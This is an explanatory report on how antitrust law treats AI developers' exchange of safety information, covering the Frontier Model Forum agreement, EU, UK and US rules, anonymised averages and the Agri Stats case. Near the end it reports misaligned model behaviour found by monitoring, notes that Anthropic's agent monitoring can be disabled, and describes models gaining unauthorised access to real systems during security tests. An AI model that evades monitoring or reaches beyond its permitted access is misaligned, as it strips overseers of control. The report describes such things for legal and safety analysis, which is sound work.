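# Which categories of AI safety information count as competitively sensitive

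## What safety information do AI developers exchange, and why does antitrust law care?

Competitively sensitive information is non-public information about a firm that could help its rivals predict or match its conduct, such as its future prices, capacity, customers or upcoming products. Antitrust law limits how freely competitors may share it. Those limits have become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models compete for customers but also want to warn each other about dangers. A warning about what a new model can do may also reveal information about an unreleased product.

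The field calls these companies frontier developers because they train and offer models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI and several Chinese firms also build large models. Most of them sell similar products to similar buyers: subscriptions to chatbots and coding assistants, and metered access for businesses that build a model into their own software. A business can often switch suppliers easily, so a lower price or an earlier release can win customers quickly.

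AI developers have reason to tell competitors about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers train their models in similar ways on overlapping data, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The developer that discovers it can fix its own model, but the others stay vulnerable until someone tells their developers. Developers also have reason to share test results about dangerous abilities. Suppose one developer's tests show that its newest model can guide an amateur through a step in making a pathogen that earlier models got wrong. Competitors a few months behind will probably build models with the same ability, and they could prepare if they knew what to test for.

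Commercial pressure discourages this kind of help. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a race to the bottom in which developers neglect safety for the sake of the next product. Felstead wants developers to collaborate, but argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter them even where their legal fears are unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

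The collaborations on Felstead's list differ a good deal in legal character. Developers could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, or share information about incidents and methods. They could also agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Firms that agree to pause are agreeing on what they will produce, whereas an information exchange only passes facts between competitors, directly or through a third party, and leaves each free to decide what to do. Much of the legal difficulty comes from cases where it is unclear whether the firms are still deciding independently.

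### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main organised channel for exchanging safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that began work in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary, narrow in scope and open only to members. The agreement's stated aim is to limit grave dangers to the public and national security, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

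The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members may share information about who might attack, how, and which technical traces would identify the attacker. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons development or offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

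These definitions leave gaps and unclear cases. A fraudster who uses a chatbot in the ordinary way to write scam letters does not clearly count as a "threat", because that category concerns attacks on the models themselves. Incident reports have no category of their own, though an incident may well involve a vulnerability.

Before the agreement took effect, the Forum tried out briefings based on work its members were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. Such cases are legally easy because competitors could read the publications themselves. Later exchanges involved legally harder material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members shared information in all three categories during the first year, including security vulnerabilities,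 collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology and computer security that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends.

The Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or which members contributed, so the amount of information the firms shared is unknown. It said that its legal and technical arrangements ensured antitrust compliance but did not describe them. The agreement is not public, and Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a notice about a capability of concern includes the model's name, its score or the date it will go on sale, which are the details an antitrust lawyer would ask about first.

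The Frontier Model Forum also plans to pilot exchanges with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and to build further channels that include governments. It followed the update with a brief on incident reporting and response in May 2026, according to *FMF Information Sharing*, its page listing its work in this area.

### Direct talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

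Three of the members were also talking to each other directly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared the effort to safety cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although a Senate bill would create a narrow one for some kinds of safety information.

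The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concerned an AI standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called in July for an American organisation, probably funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) explains that the model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the discussions had begun before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly urged AI companies on 12 September to coordinate on testing and auditing.

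By late September the three firms intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body's standards would cover pre-release testing, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Courts have shielded some self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, as it does FINRA. A private AI body without such supervision could not count on the same treatment.

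Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez objected to who writes the guardrails for AI and whose interests they protect, but did not dispute that AI needs them.

### The legal rules in outline

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It applies only to agreements between separate firms, so a developer that decides on its own to delay a model or publish its test results does not violate it. Not every agreement between competitors violates it either, because the Supreme Court reads it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

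Under the per se rule, courts presume that agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide customers are unreasonable. They condemn these agreements without examining their effects, and good intentions are no defense. Most other arrangements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the arrangement harms competition in a relevant market, for instance through higher prices or lower quality. The defendants may then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may reply that they could have achieved it by less restrictive means. Whether greater safety counts as a benefit to competition is contested.

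The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. This concept covers information exchange more directly than the American text does, because EU courts presume that a firm that receives a competitor's plans and stays active in the market takes them into account. Article 101 also exempts arrangements that meet four conditions, one of which is that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 contains a very similar prohibition.

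In the United States, several parties can sue a company under antitrust law. The Department of Justice can bring civil cases and, for the most serious conduct, criminal ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can also sue. Injured private parties can recover three times their damages, and Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports one such suit over an alleged slowdown of AI development. Informal reassurance from one federal agency therefore gives limited protection, because it does not bind the courts or the other possible plaintiffs. In Europe, the Commission and national authorities can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and injured customers can claim damages in national courts.

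Exchanging information can expose competitors to antitrust liability in two ways. First, it can serve as evidence of an unwritten agreement. If three developers raise their prices for business access by about the same amount in the same month, that alone proves little, since each may have reacted separately to higher chip prices. But if their safety teams had privately exchanged figures on the cost of screening each request for dangerous content, a plaintiff could argue that the developers coordinated the increases, and a court might let a jury decide.

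The exchange can also be an unlawful restraint in itself, even if the firms never agreed on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, without promising to stick to any price. The Supreme Court found a violation because the exchanges had tended to stabilise prices in a market with few dominant sellers. In a 1978 case about plasterboard, it added that such exchanges are not illegal per se, so a court must consider the industry's structure and the nature of the information. The same analysis applies to safety information, so its exact content matters more than whether it is called safety information.

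### Missing guidance from the US agencies

For many years American companies could consult official guidance on such questions. In 2023 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their health care policy statements, including Statement 6, which had set out a safe harbour for exchanges of price and cost information. Lawyers had relied on it far beyond health care, according to a contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The withdrawals did not change the law itself. The agencies offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*.

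On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidance, with information and data sharing as a possible subject. They took comments until 24 April. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July and appear to have published no draft by early December 2026. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

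Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but saw value in guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

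### The kinds of information at issue

None of the Forum's three categories mentions prices, output or customers. Safety information can still disclose them, and the risk differs from one kind to the next. The main kinds are:

- results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- incident reports, including reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not;
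- misuse intelligence, meaning information about who abuses AI models, how they do it and how developers can recognise them;
- safeguard techniques, such as the design of a classifier that blocks dangerous requests;
- compute figures, in particular the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model;
- safety budgets, staffing levels and the cost of running safeguards;
- release timing, including the dates of safety tests that come shortly before a launch.

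## What makes information competitively sensitive?

Neither the Sherman Act nor Article 101 mentions information exchange, so courts and enforcement agencies have had to work out which facts competitors should keep from one another. The fullest account is Chapter 6 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which calls competitively sensitive information "commercially sensitive". The Commission asks whether an exchange reduces uncertainty about how the market will operate and is therefore likely to influence competitors' commercial strategy.

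Uncertainty about rivals' plans pushes firms to compete. A developer that does not know whether a rival is about to cut the price of business access may cut its own price first. If it learns that the rival plans no cut, it can leave its price alone. Customers then pay more than they would have, even though neither firm has promised anything. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), a court filing about the data company Agri Stats, describes the same effect as an increase in "market observability", meaning how well firms can see their competitors' choices. Firms that expect competitors to notice a price cut and match it have less reason to cut. Firms that already collude can use the same information to detect any firm that breaks the agreement.

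### The European, British and American definitions

The European Commission regards information on prices as generally sensitive, even if exchanging it has no direct effect on what end users pay. It also lists costs, capacity, production, quantities, market shares, customers, plans to enter or leave a market, and other important parts of a firm's strategy that the firm would have no incentive to reveal in a genuinely competitive market. For an AI developer, clear examples would include the price it intends to charge for a new model, the cost of answering a request, the number of chips it will have next year and the names of its largest customers.

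EU law prohibits some exchanges of information "by object", so an authority does not have to prove their effects on competition. Past examples include exchanges of future pricing intentions, current and future production capacity, and forecasts of demand or sales. A 2021 decision about car emissions provides another example, future product characteristics that matter to consumers. An unreleased model's programming skill would easily fit that description. Its ability to help someone grow a pathogen fits less well, although drug companies may be willing to pay for the same knowledge of biology.

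The Commission also lists information that is generally not sensitive, such as the overall state of an industry, public policy, non-confidential technical matters like health and safety standards, general technology that no firm owns, and non-strategic technical or scientific data that benefit consumers. A method for testing whether a model refuses requests about nerve agents would seem to belong on this list, as would a shared definition of a near miss. But the Commission excludes individual companies' plans, so competitors may discuss whether a piece of equipment suits a task, but not whether one of them intends to adopt it. By the same reasoning, AI developers could discuss how well a type of classifier detects dangerous biology questions, but not one developer's plan to install it in the spring.

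In one of the Commission's worked examples, competitors worried about stricter environmental rules meet to prepare a common position for lawmakers and exchange information about the environmental characteristics of their existing products. The Commission sees no restriction of competition as long as the information is historical and does not reveal anyone's intended market strategy. If the firms go on to discuss products in development, they might reach an understanding that nobody will sell anything cleaner than the law requires. AI developers that described their planned safeguards to each other could reach a similar understanding about safety, and customers would get less safe products.

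*Horizontal agreements* (August 2023), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains how the CMA applies the Competition Act 1998 to agreements between competitors. It takes much the same approach to information exchange as the EU text. It covers potential competitors as well as actual ones, so a well-funded start-up that has not yet released a model may count.

The United States has no comparable list in force. The closest equivalent for safety work is the 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, issued by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. Companies had hesitated to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers feared antitrust trouble. The agencies replied that technical threat data differ greatly from current or future prices, output or business plans. Their main example was a threat signature,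 a string of data that identifies a particular virus. A company that receives the signature can block the virus, but it learns nothing about what the sender will charge or produce.

The agencies relied on a precedent from the power industry. In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, to let energy companies share security practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later real-time data about attacks. The department decided not to object, because the participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

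A jailbreak is similar enough to a threat signature for the same reasoning to apply. The ban on discussing future products is harder to apply to AI. A power company can describe a virus without mentioning the electricity it sells, but an AI developer that finds its next model can help with a cyberattack has to discuss the product to describe the danger. The 2014 statement does not address this situation, and the agencies stressed that their analysis depends heavily on the facts. They also based much of their general framework on the competitor collaboration guidelines that they withdrew in 2024.

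### Trade secrets, confidential information and dangerous information

"Sensitive" has a narrower meaning in antitrust than in everyday use, where it can describe almost anything a company would not want made public. The antitrust meaning overlaps only partly with three other reasons to keep information private.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and an EU directive, both from 2016, define it roughly this way. These laws protect the owner against theft but do not stop it from sharing the secret with anyone. A technique for cleaning training data could be very valuable to a competitor without revealing anything about the owner's next price or release. A sales director who phones a competitor to say that prices will rise in March has made no effort to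 protect that information, so it can hardly be a trade secret after the call, but it is still highly competitively sensitive.

Competitively sensitive information overlaps with trade secrets. The European Commission describes sensitive information as information a firm needs to protect to keep its competitive position, and most trade secrets fit that description. The Justice Department has a separate worry that if competitors can quickly copy an efficient firm's production methods, firms have less reason to invest in becoming efficient.

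Information is confidential if someone has a duty not to pass it on, but that alone does not make it competitively sensitive. If a user tells a chatbot about a plan to hurt a relative, the developer may owe that user privacy, but no competitor could use the conversation to predict anything about the market. A developer can usually waive confidentiality for its own sales forecast, but its consent does not make it lawful to give the forecast to a competitor.

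Information can also be dangerous to publish without belonging to any of these categories. A model might use public scientific papers to assemble instructions for making a toxin, and those instructions would reveal nothing about the developer's commercial plans. Information can also be highly sensitive without endangering anyone, such as a plan to halve the price of a subscription.

A precaution against one of these risks may not reduce another. A non-disclosure agreement protects trade secrets and confidences by keeping information within a group. If the group's members are competitors, the antitrust problem remains, and the secrecy may add to it. The Justice Department treats asymmetry as a separate risk because sellers who know one another's figures have an advantage over buyers who do not. The Commission adds that an exchange can harm competitors outside it if the information is important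 for competing and the participants hold a large share of the market. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is open only to members, so the Commission's concern could apply to it.

Publishing information can remedy asymmetry, since facts that a company has made genuinely public are usually no longer sensitive. But developers cannot safely publish a working jailbreak or a method of making a pathogen more contagious. They have to keep such material within a small group and reduce the antitrust risk in other ways, mainly by removing whatever the recipients do not need.

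### Detail, form, frequency and the number of competitors

How sensitive information is depends on its form as well as its subject. The European Commission regards information as more sensitive when it is detailed and recipients can tell which firm supplied it. For example, a developer might warn that current methods can produce models able to help a novice culture a virus, and attach a test for this ability. Competitors can act on that warning, but if the developer adds the model's name, its score and the date training ended, they can also estimate how far ahead the developer is and when the model might launch.

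Information can be competitively sensitive even when it leaves out details. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, summarizes recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2024 the Court defined strategic information broadly, as data that the participants in an exchange don't already know and that are likely to reduce their uncertainty about a competitor's future conduct on a matter on which firms compete. The note concludes that the category is open-ended and that no general rule can set a level of detail below which information is harmless. An engineer's remark that "we need the biology safeguards finished by June" contains no score, price or model name, but it could still reduce the uncertainty of a competitor that already suspects a summer release.

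The Justice Department also considers how reliable the information is. Figures checked by a trusted outsider carry more risk because competitors can rely on them more. This creates a conflict for AI safety, where outside auditing is a common demand. An auditor's confirmation makes a dangerous-capability result more useful as a warning, but it also makes any commercial information in the result more useful to competitors.

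According to the Commission, raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, particularly if each recipient has its own method of processing them. A competitor learns less at first glance from a file of a model's answers to biology questions than from a score on a common scale. But raw files often contain details that a summary leaves out, such as timestamps, internal version names and customers' account details. AI developers are also unusually well equipped to extract these details, since their products are good at reading large quantities of untidy text. Developers therefore could not rely much on the distinction between raw and processed data.

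Frequent exchanges make it easier to follow what a competitor is doing. What counts as frequent depends on the market. The Commission notes that a quarterly exchange may be frequent where firms change prices a few times a year, but infrequent where they change them several times a day. For example, a yearly industry-wide count of the requests blocked by developers' safeguards would reveal little about any one company. A live feed of blocked requests, broken down by developer, would let competitors track one another's traffic, since blocked requests tend to increase with total requests. A live feed of new jailbreaks carries much less risk because its contents do not describe any company's business. The Commission warns, however, that even a single exchange can be a problem if the information is sensitive enough.

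The number of competitors matters because a few firms can watch one another more easily than many can. Frontier AI has few leading firms, and training a competitive model costs so much that newcomers struggle to enter. The Commission treats both conditions as favourable to collusion. It also says that collusion is harder where demand is volatile, products differ and some firms are growing fast, all of which are true of AI. Developers could fairly argue that their market is too unsettled for a modest exchange of information to restrict competition.

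A court would first have to decide which companies compete in that market. Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download, and these might undercut American developers that tried to keep prices high. Some business customers may refuse to use Chinese models for security reasons. If a court treated those customers as a separate market, it would find fewer competitors and more reason for concern.

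### How much do averages and anonymous figures hide?

Companies often try to avoid these problems by exchanging averages. Suppose two developers tell a trade association how much they spend to screen a thousand requests for dangerous content, and the association reports an average of 40 cents. If one of them spends 30 cents, it can double the average and subtract its own figure to learn that its competitor spends exactly 50 cents.

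With three developers and the same average, the total is 120 cents. The developer that spends 30 learns that the other two spend 90 between them, or 45 on average, but not what each one spends. In general, if *n* firms contribute equally to an average *A* and one firm's figure is *x*, the others average (*nA* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). With five developers, the remaining four would average 42.5 cents.

Outside knowledge can undo this protection. If one of the other two developers in the group of three has published its figure of 48 cents, the third must be spending 42. A change in membership can be just as revealing. Suppose four firms average 40 cents, a fifth joins, and the average rises to 44 while the others' costs stay the same. The total has risen from 160 to 220 cents, so the newcomer spends 60. Anyone who reads both reports can work that out, including people who contributed no data.

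A weighted average exposes large firms most. Suppose everyone in the industry knows that no developer spends less than 20 or more than 60 cents. In the group of three, with equal weights, the developer that spends 30 can conclude only that each competitor spends between 30 and 60. With five equal contributors, it could not narrow the range at all. Now suppose the association weights the average by sales, and one competitor has 70% of them while the other two developers have 15% each. If the average is still 40, the developer that spends 30 can conclude that the largest firm spends between about 38 and 46 cents.

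For many years, American companies could rely on a safety zone in the agencies' health care statements. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. At least five providers also had to contribute to each statistic, none could account for more than 25% of it, and recipients must not be able to identify any provider's figures. A survey outside the safety zone was not automatically illegal.

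The agencies ended the zone in 2023 by withdrawing the statements. Its thresholds are still a useful test of how well a statistic hides its contributors, but meeting them offers no legal protection. Even under the old rules, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum might not have qualified. They could supply five contributors, but one member could easily have accounted for more than 25% of a figure weighted by revenue or number of users.

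Economists have also become less confident in averages as a safeguard. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, reports recent research showing that aggregated data can still help firms coordinate if they can draw sufficiently precise conclusions about competitors from it. The Commission gives the extreme case of a small, stable group of colluding firms, where a fall in the average price may show that somebody has cheated, and the group can retaliate without knowing who.

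Counts can also reveal individual results. Suppose four developers each have an unreleased model, and a neutral body tells them that three of the models have crossed a danger threshold. A developer whose own model has not crossed it then knows that all three competitors' models have. If the body had reported two, that developer would not know which two competitors' models had crossed.

### The Agri Stats case

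The best evidence on anonymous data comes from a case in the meat industry. Agri Stats collected figures on prices, costs and production from US processors of chicken, pork and turkey, checked them, converted them to common measures and sent the processors detailed reports. The Justice Department sued the company in September 2023, and six states joined the case. The government challenged the information exchange itself, a legal theory that WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls rare for the agencies.

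The reports did not name the company behind each figure. According to the complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), processors worked out the names anyway. An employee of the turkey producer Butterball boasted, "I can pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty". Tyson, one of the largest processors, held regular meetings to identify competitors' pork plants, a practice its staff called the "naming process". An employee at another company considered identifying competitors part of her official duties.

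Matching the figures to companies and plants was often simple because each report listed the participants. An unusual product or way of working might identify a plant. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often printed figures to four decimal places. Once he had identified a plant in one table, he could search other reports for the same number and find the rest of its data. Some price comparisons covered only two sellers, so the average revealed as much as in the two-firm example above. The complaint alleges that Agri Stats knew what its customers were doing and did nothing to stop it.

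AI developers would face the same problem with anonymous test results. If a confidential table shows that an unnamed model scored 61.37% on a virology test, and a developer later publishes that score, anyone with the table can tell which row is the developer's and see results it never published. Rounding the score would help. Transcripts are harder to disguise, since a model's phrasing may reveal which company built it.

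Marc Rysman, an economist working for the government, tried to measure the harm by comparing prices before and after Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports because of private lawsuits. After accounting for other influences, Rysman found that pork prices had fallen by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price if the reports showed it was low as they were to cut a price if the reports showed it was high. These figures come from one side's expert, and the case settled before they could be tested at trial. They also concern detailed sales reports, which are very different from anything that AI safety teams say they exchange.

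The parties filed the proposed settlement in May 2026. Agri Stats would have to stop its sales reports and replace most data on individual plants and companies with industry averages or averages for each quarter of the industry. It could no longer tell customers which companies, or how many, had contributed to a report. A statistic covering at least half of a segment's sales would need data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70%. Agri Stats would also have to sell most of its reports to any interested buyer, so that supermarkets could see the same information as processors.

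These limits on contributors are much looser than those of the old safety zone. If one firm supplies 70% of the data behind a statistic, the statistic can come close to revealing that firm's figure. The Justice Department relies on a combination of restrictions, including public access and a court-appointed monitor, so an AI body that copied only the three-firm rule could take little reassurance from the case. The settlement also binds only Agri Stats.

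The campaign group Economic Liberties condemned the deal as too weak, objecting among other things that reports could still show individual processors how they compare with competitors. The Department of Justice maintains that the settlement bans rankings and the old sales reports, although a subsidiary of Agri Stats may continue to sell less detailed price data. The public had 60 days from 5 June to comment, after which the judge could approve the settlement if satisfied that it was in the public interest. The court does not appear to have approved it by early December 2026, but Agri Stats agreed to follow the terms in the meantime. In a separate case, a judge approved the company's no-cash settlement with consumers on 1 September (Vickers, 2026, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*).

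### How old is old?

Information generally becomes less sensitive with age, because it says less about what a firm will do next. The European Commission treats information as historical if, for instance, its age is several times the length of the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract. In past cases the Commission accepted company data more than a year old as historical, but it sets no general age threshold. The Justice Department likewise notes that prices from several months ago may still be current if customers renew their contracts only once a year.

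Agri Stats would have to use data at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old where they reflect production decisions. The longer period makes sense because old production data can reveal future output. Chicken processors reported how many breeding chicks they had placed on farms. The birds begin to lay about six months later, so a processor could see a competitor's expansion coming long before any extra meat reached the shops. Similarly, in AI, a months-old record of a chip order or the start of a large training run can still provide information about an unreleased product.

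The Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of using competing landlords' private data to push rents up. Under the settlement they proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its pricing models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old, and its software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. Many apartment leases last a year, so data that old mostly describe rents that have since come up for renewal.

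AI models become outdated quickly, so their capability results probably don't stay competitively sensitive for long. Suppose that the best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by about three months. Anyone with enough computing power would then have long had access to the general abilities of a year-old closed model, and competitors would learn little from its test scores about what its developer can do today. Treating capability results as sensitive for twelve months would be very cautious, and three or six months might be enough.

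There are two reasons not to shorten the period too far. First, information can help competitors predict a company's conduct even after they have caught up with it. A single old score may be worthless, but a series of scores shows how fast a developer improves from one model to the next, which a competitor can use to project future scores. Second, the Commission's rule of thumb suggests a longer wait. If developers replace their leading models and revise their prices every three or four months, "several times" that interval is about a year.

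Information also stays sensitive for different lengths of time. A model's list price no longer interests competitors once a successor replaces the model. A discount in a two-year contract with a large bank remains current until the contract ends, and a ten-year data centre lease affects a developer's capacity for all ten years. A single age limit for all safety information would therefore be too long for test results and too short for information that reveals long-term costs or capacity.

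Delaying disclosure works best for statistics and reviews of past incidents, which nobody has to act on at once. It does not work for urgent warnings. If downloadable models were three months behind the leading ones, a developer that waited 12 months to warn competitors about a dangerous new ability would be telling them about something anyone could have downloaded nine months earlier. Because an urgent warning has to be recent, its sender can lower the antitrust risk only by changing its content. The warning can describe the ability and how to test for it while leaving out the model's name, exact score and planned release.

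## What changes when the information is already public?

AI developers already publish a good deal about safety. They usually release a model with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Competitors can read these cards. The European Commission usually does not regard information as sensitive if a firm has made it public for legitimate reasons and all competitors and customers can readily obtain it.

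### When is information "genuinely public"?

The Commission does not treat information as public if the cost of collecting it deters other firms and customers from doing so, even if nobody is hiding it. The fact that a competitor could piece information together by asking customers does not make it readily accessible either. For example, a developer's list prices are public because they are on its website, but the discounts it gives to banks are not, even if dozens of purchasing departments know them.

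Safeguard performance is a harder case. A competitor could measure another developer's safeguards by sending its model tens of thousands of harmful requests and counting the refusals. But it would have to write good test requests, pay for the answers and probably lose some accounts, and few customers would go to that trouble. If the developer privately sent the competitor a table of its refusal rates, the competitor could skip this work, so the table could count as non-public even though it describes a product that anyone can buy.

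Britain's competition authority, the CMA, calls its version of the test "genuinely public". *Collaborating with competitors*, a summary of the final guidance by the law firm CMS, explains that information fails the test if the time and cost involved would discourage businesses or customers from gathering it. The firm thinks the CMA goes further than the Commission in that it could treat some exchanges of publicly available information as restrictions "by object", for instance where competitors send each other pricing data directly and so reassure each other about their future conduct. The CMA also considers that a price may be more reliable coming from the competitor than from a customer.

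Linklaters, also a law firm, criticised this approach in *New guidance in the UK for horizontal agreements… but pitfalls remain* when the CMA published its draft in January 2023. The firm argued that whether information is public should depend on the cost of collecting it, and could not see why the recipient's trust in the sender should matter as well.

Private confirmation of public information can tell a competitor something new, although the criticism is fair as a matter of definition. Suppose a developer has published a policy of holding back any model above a certain danger threshold until it has better safeguards. Competitors may doubt that the developer will keep to the policy after a quarter of poor financial results. If the developer's head of safety phones a competitor and says the company still intends to follow it, the call repeats public information but gives the competitor less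 reason to fear a sudden release.

The Commission addresses some of the same issues without a reliability test. It warns that competitors can still reduce uncertainty by exchanging published information in finer detail or more often than the public receives it, or by adding comments that hint at joint action. Publishing a type of information does not make it safe to exchange the same type privately later. For example, a developer that publishes an overall refusal rate in every system card could not assume it may send competitors a weekly rate for each subject.

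The Commission also considers further exchanges of information more problematic in a market that is already transparent, because firms have less uncertainty left to compete on. Developers can therefore rely on a long public record only for the facts it contains, and that record may make the few facts they still keep private more sensitive.

### What must developers publish, and what may they redact?

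California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, sets a minimum for what the largest developers must publish. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that gives the model's release date and intended uses, summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and states how much outside evaluators were involved.

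Because SB 53 requires summaries, a developer can probably comply without publishing its score on each test. The required contents do not include training compute, safety spending or future release dates. Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it.

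The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. Details that appear only in the AI Office's copy are not public, so they are not safe to share with competitors just because a regulator has them.

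### What do developers disclose in practice?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, is low. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Roughly half of the text that its AI agents process passes through one monitor, and researchers review about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand. Anthropic also admits that monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

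The report also covers a model that Anthropic had not released and identified only as "Model 2". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well it could substitute for researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, another of the company's strongest models. Because Anthropic disclosed this lead, any competitor may now discuss both scores, even though nobody outside the company could buy Model 2 at the time.

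OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes examples of misaligned behaviour that the company found by simulating the model's internal use. Other developers can learn from these examples which failures to look for and one possible way to find them. The examples do not reveal what the model costs to run or when its successor will appear.

Incident reports contain other kinds of detail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2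 million of these for closer review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

Anthropic gives those totals but refers to the company that built the tests only as an "evaluation partner". It dates the fourth incident to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September, when Anthropic published this, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months and the detail had no commercial value. In January, competitors would have learned from it that a new model was far enough along for security testing.

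Developers also publish threat reports, which describe attempts to misuse their models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites a recent threat report as evidence that the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. That is enough to prompt other developers to look for similar attempts. But they would need account details to recognise the same people on their own services, and those details raise separate questions about customers and privacy.

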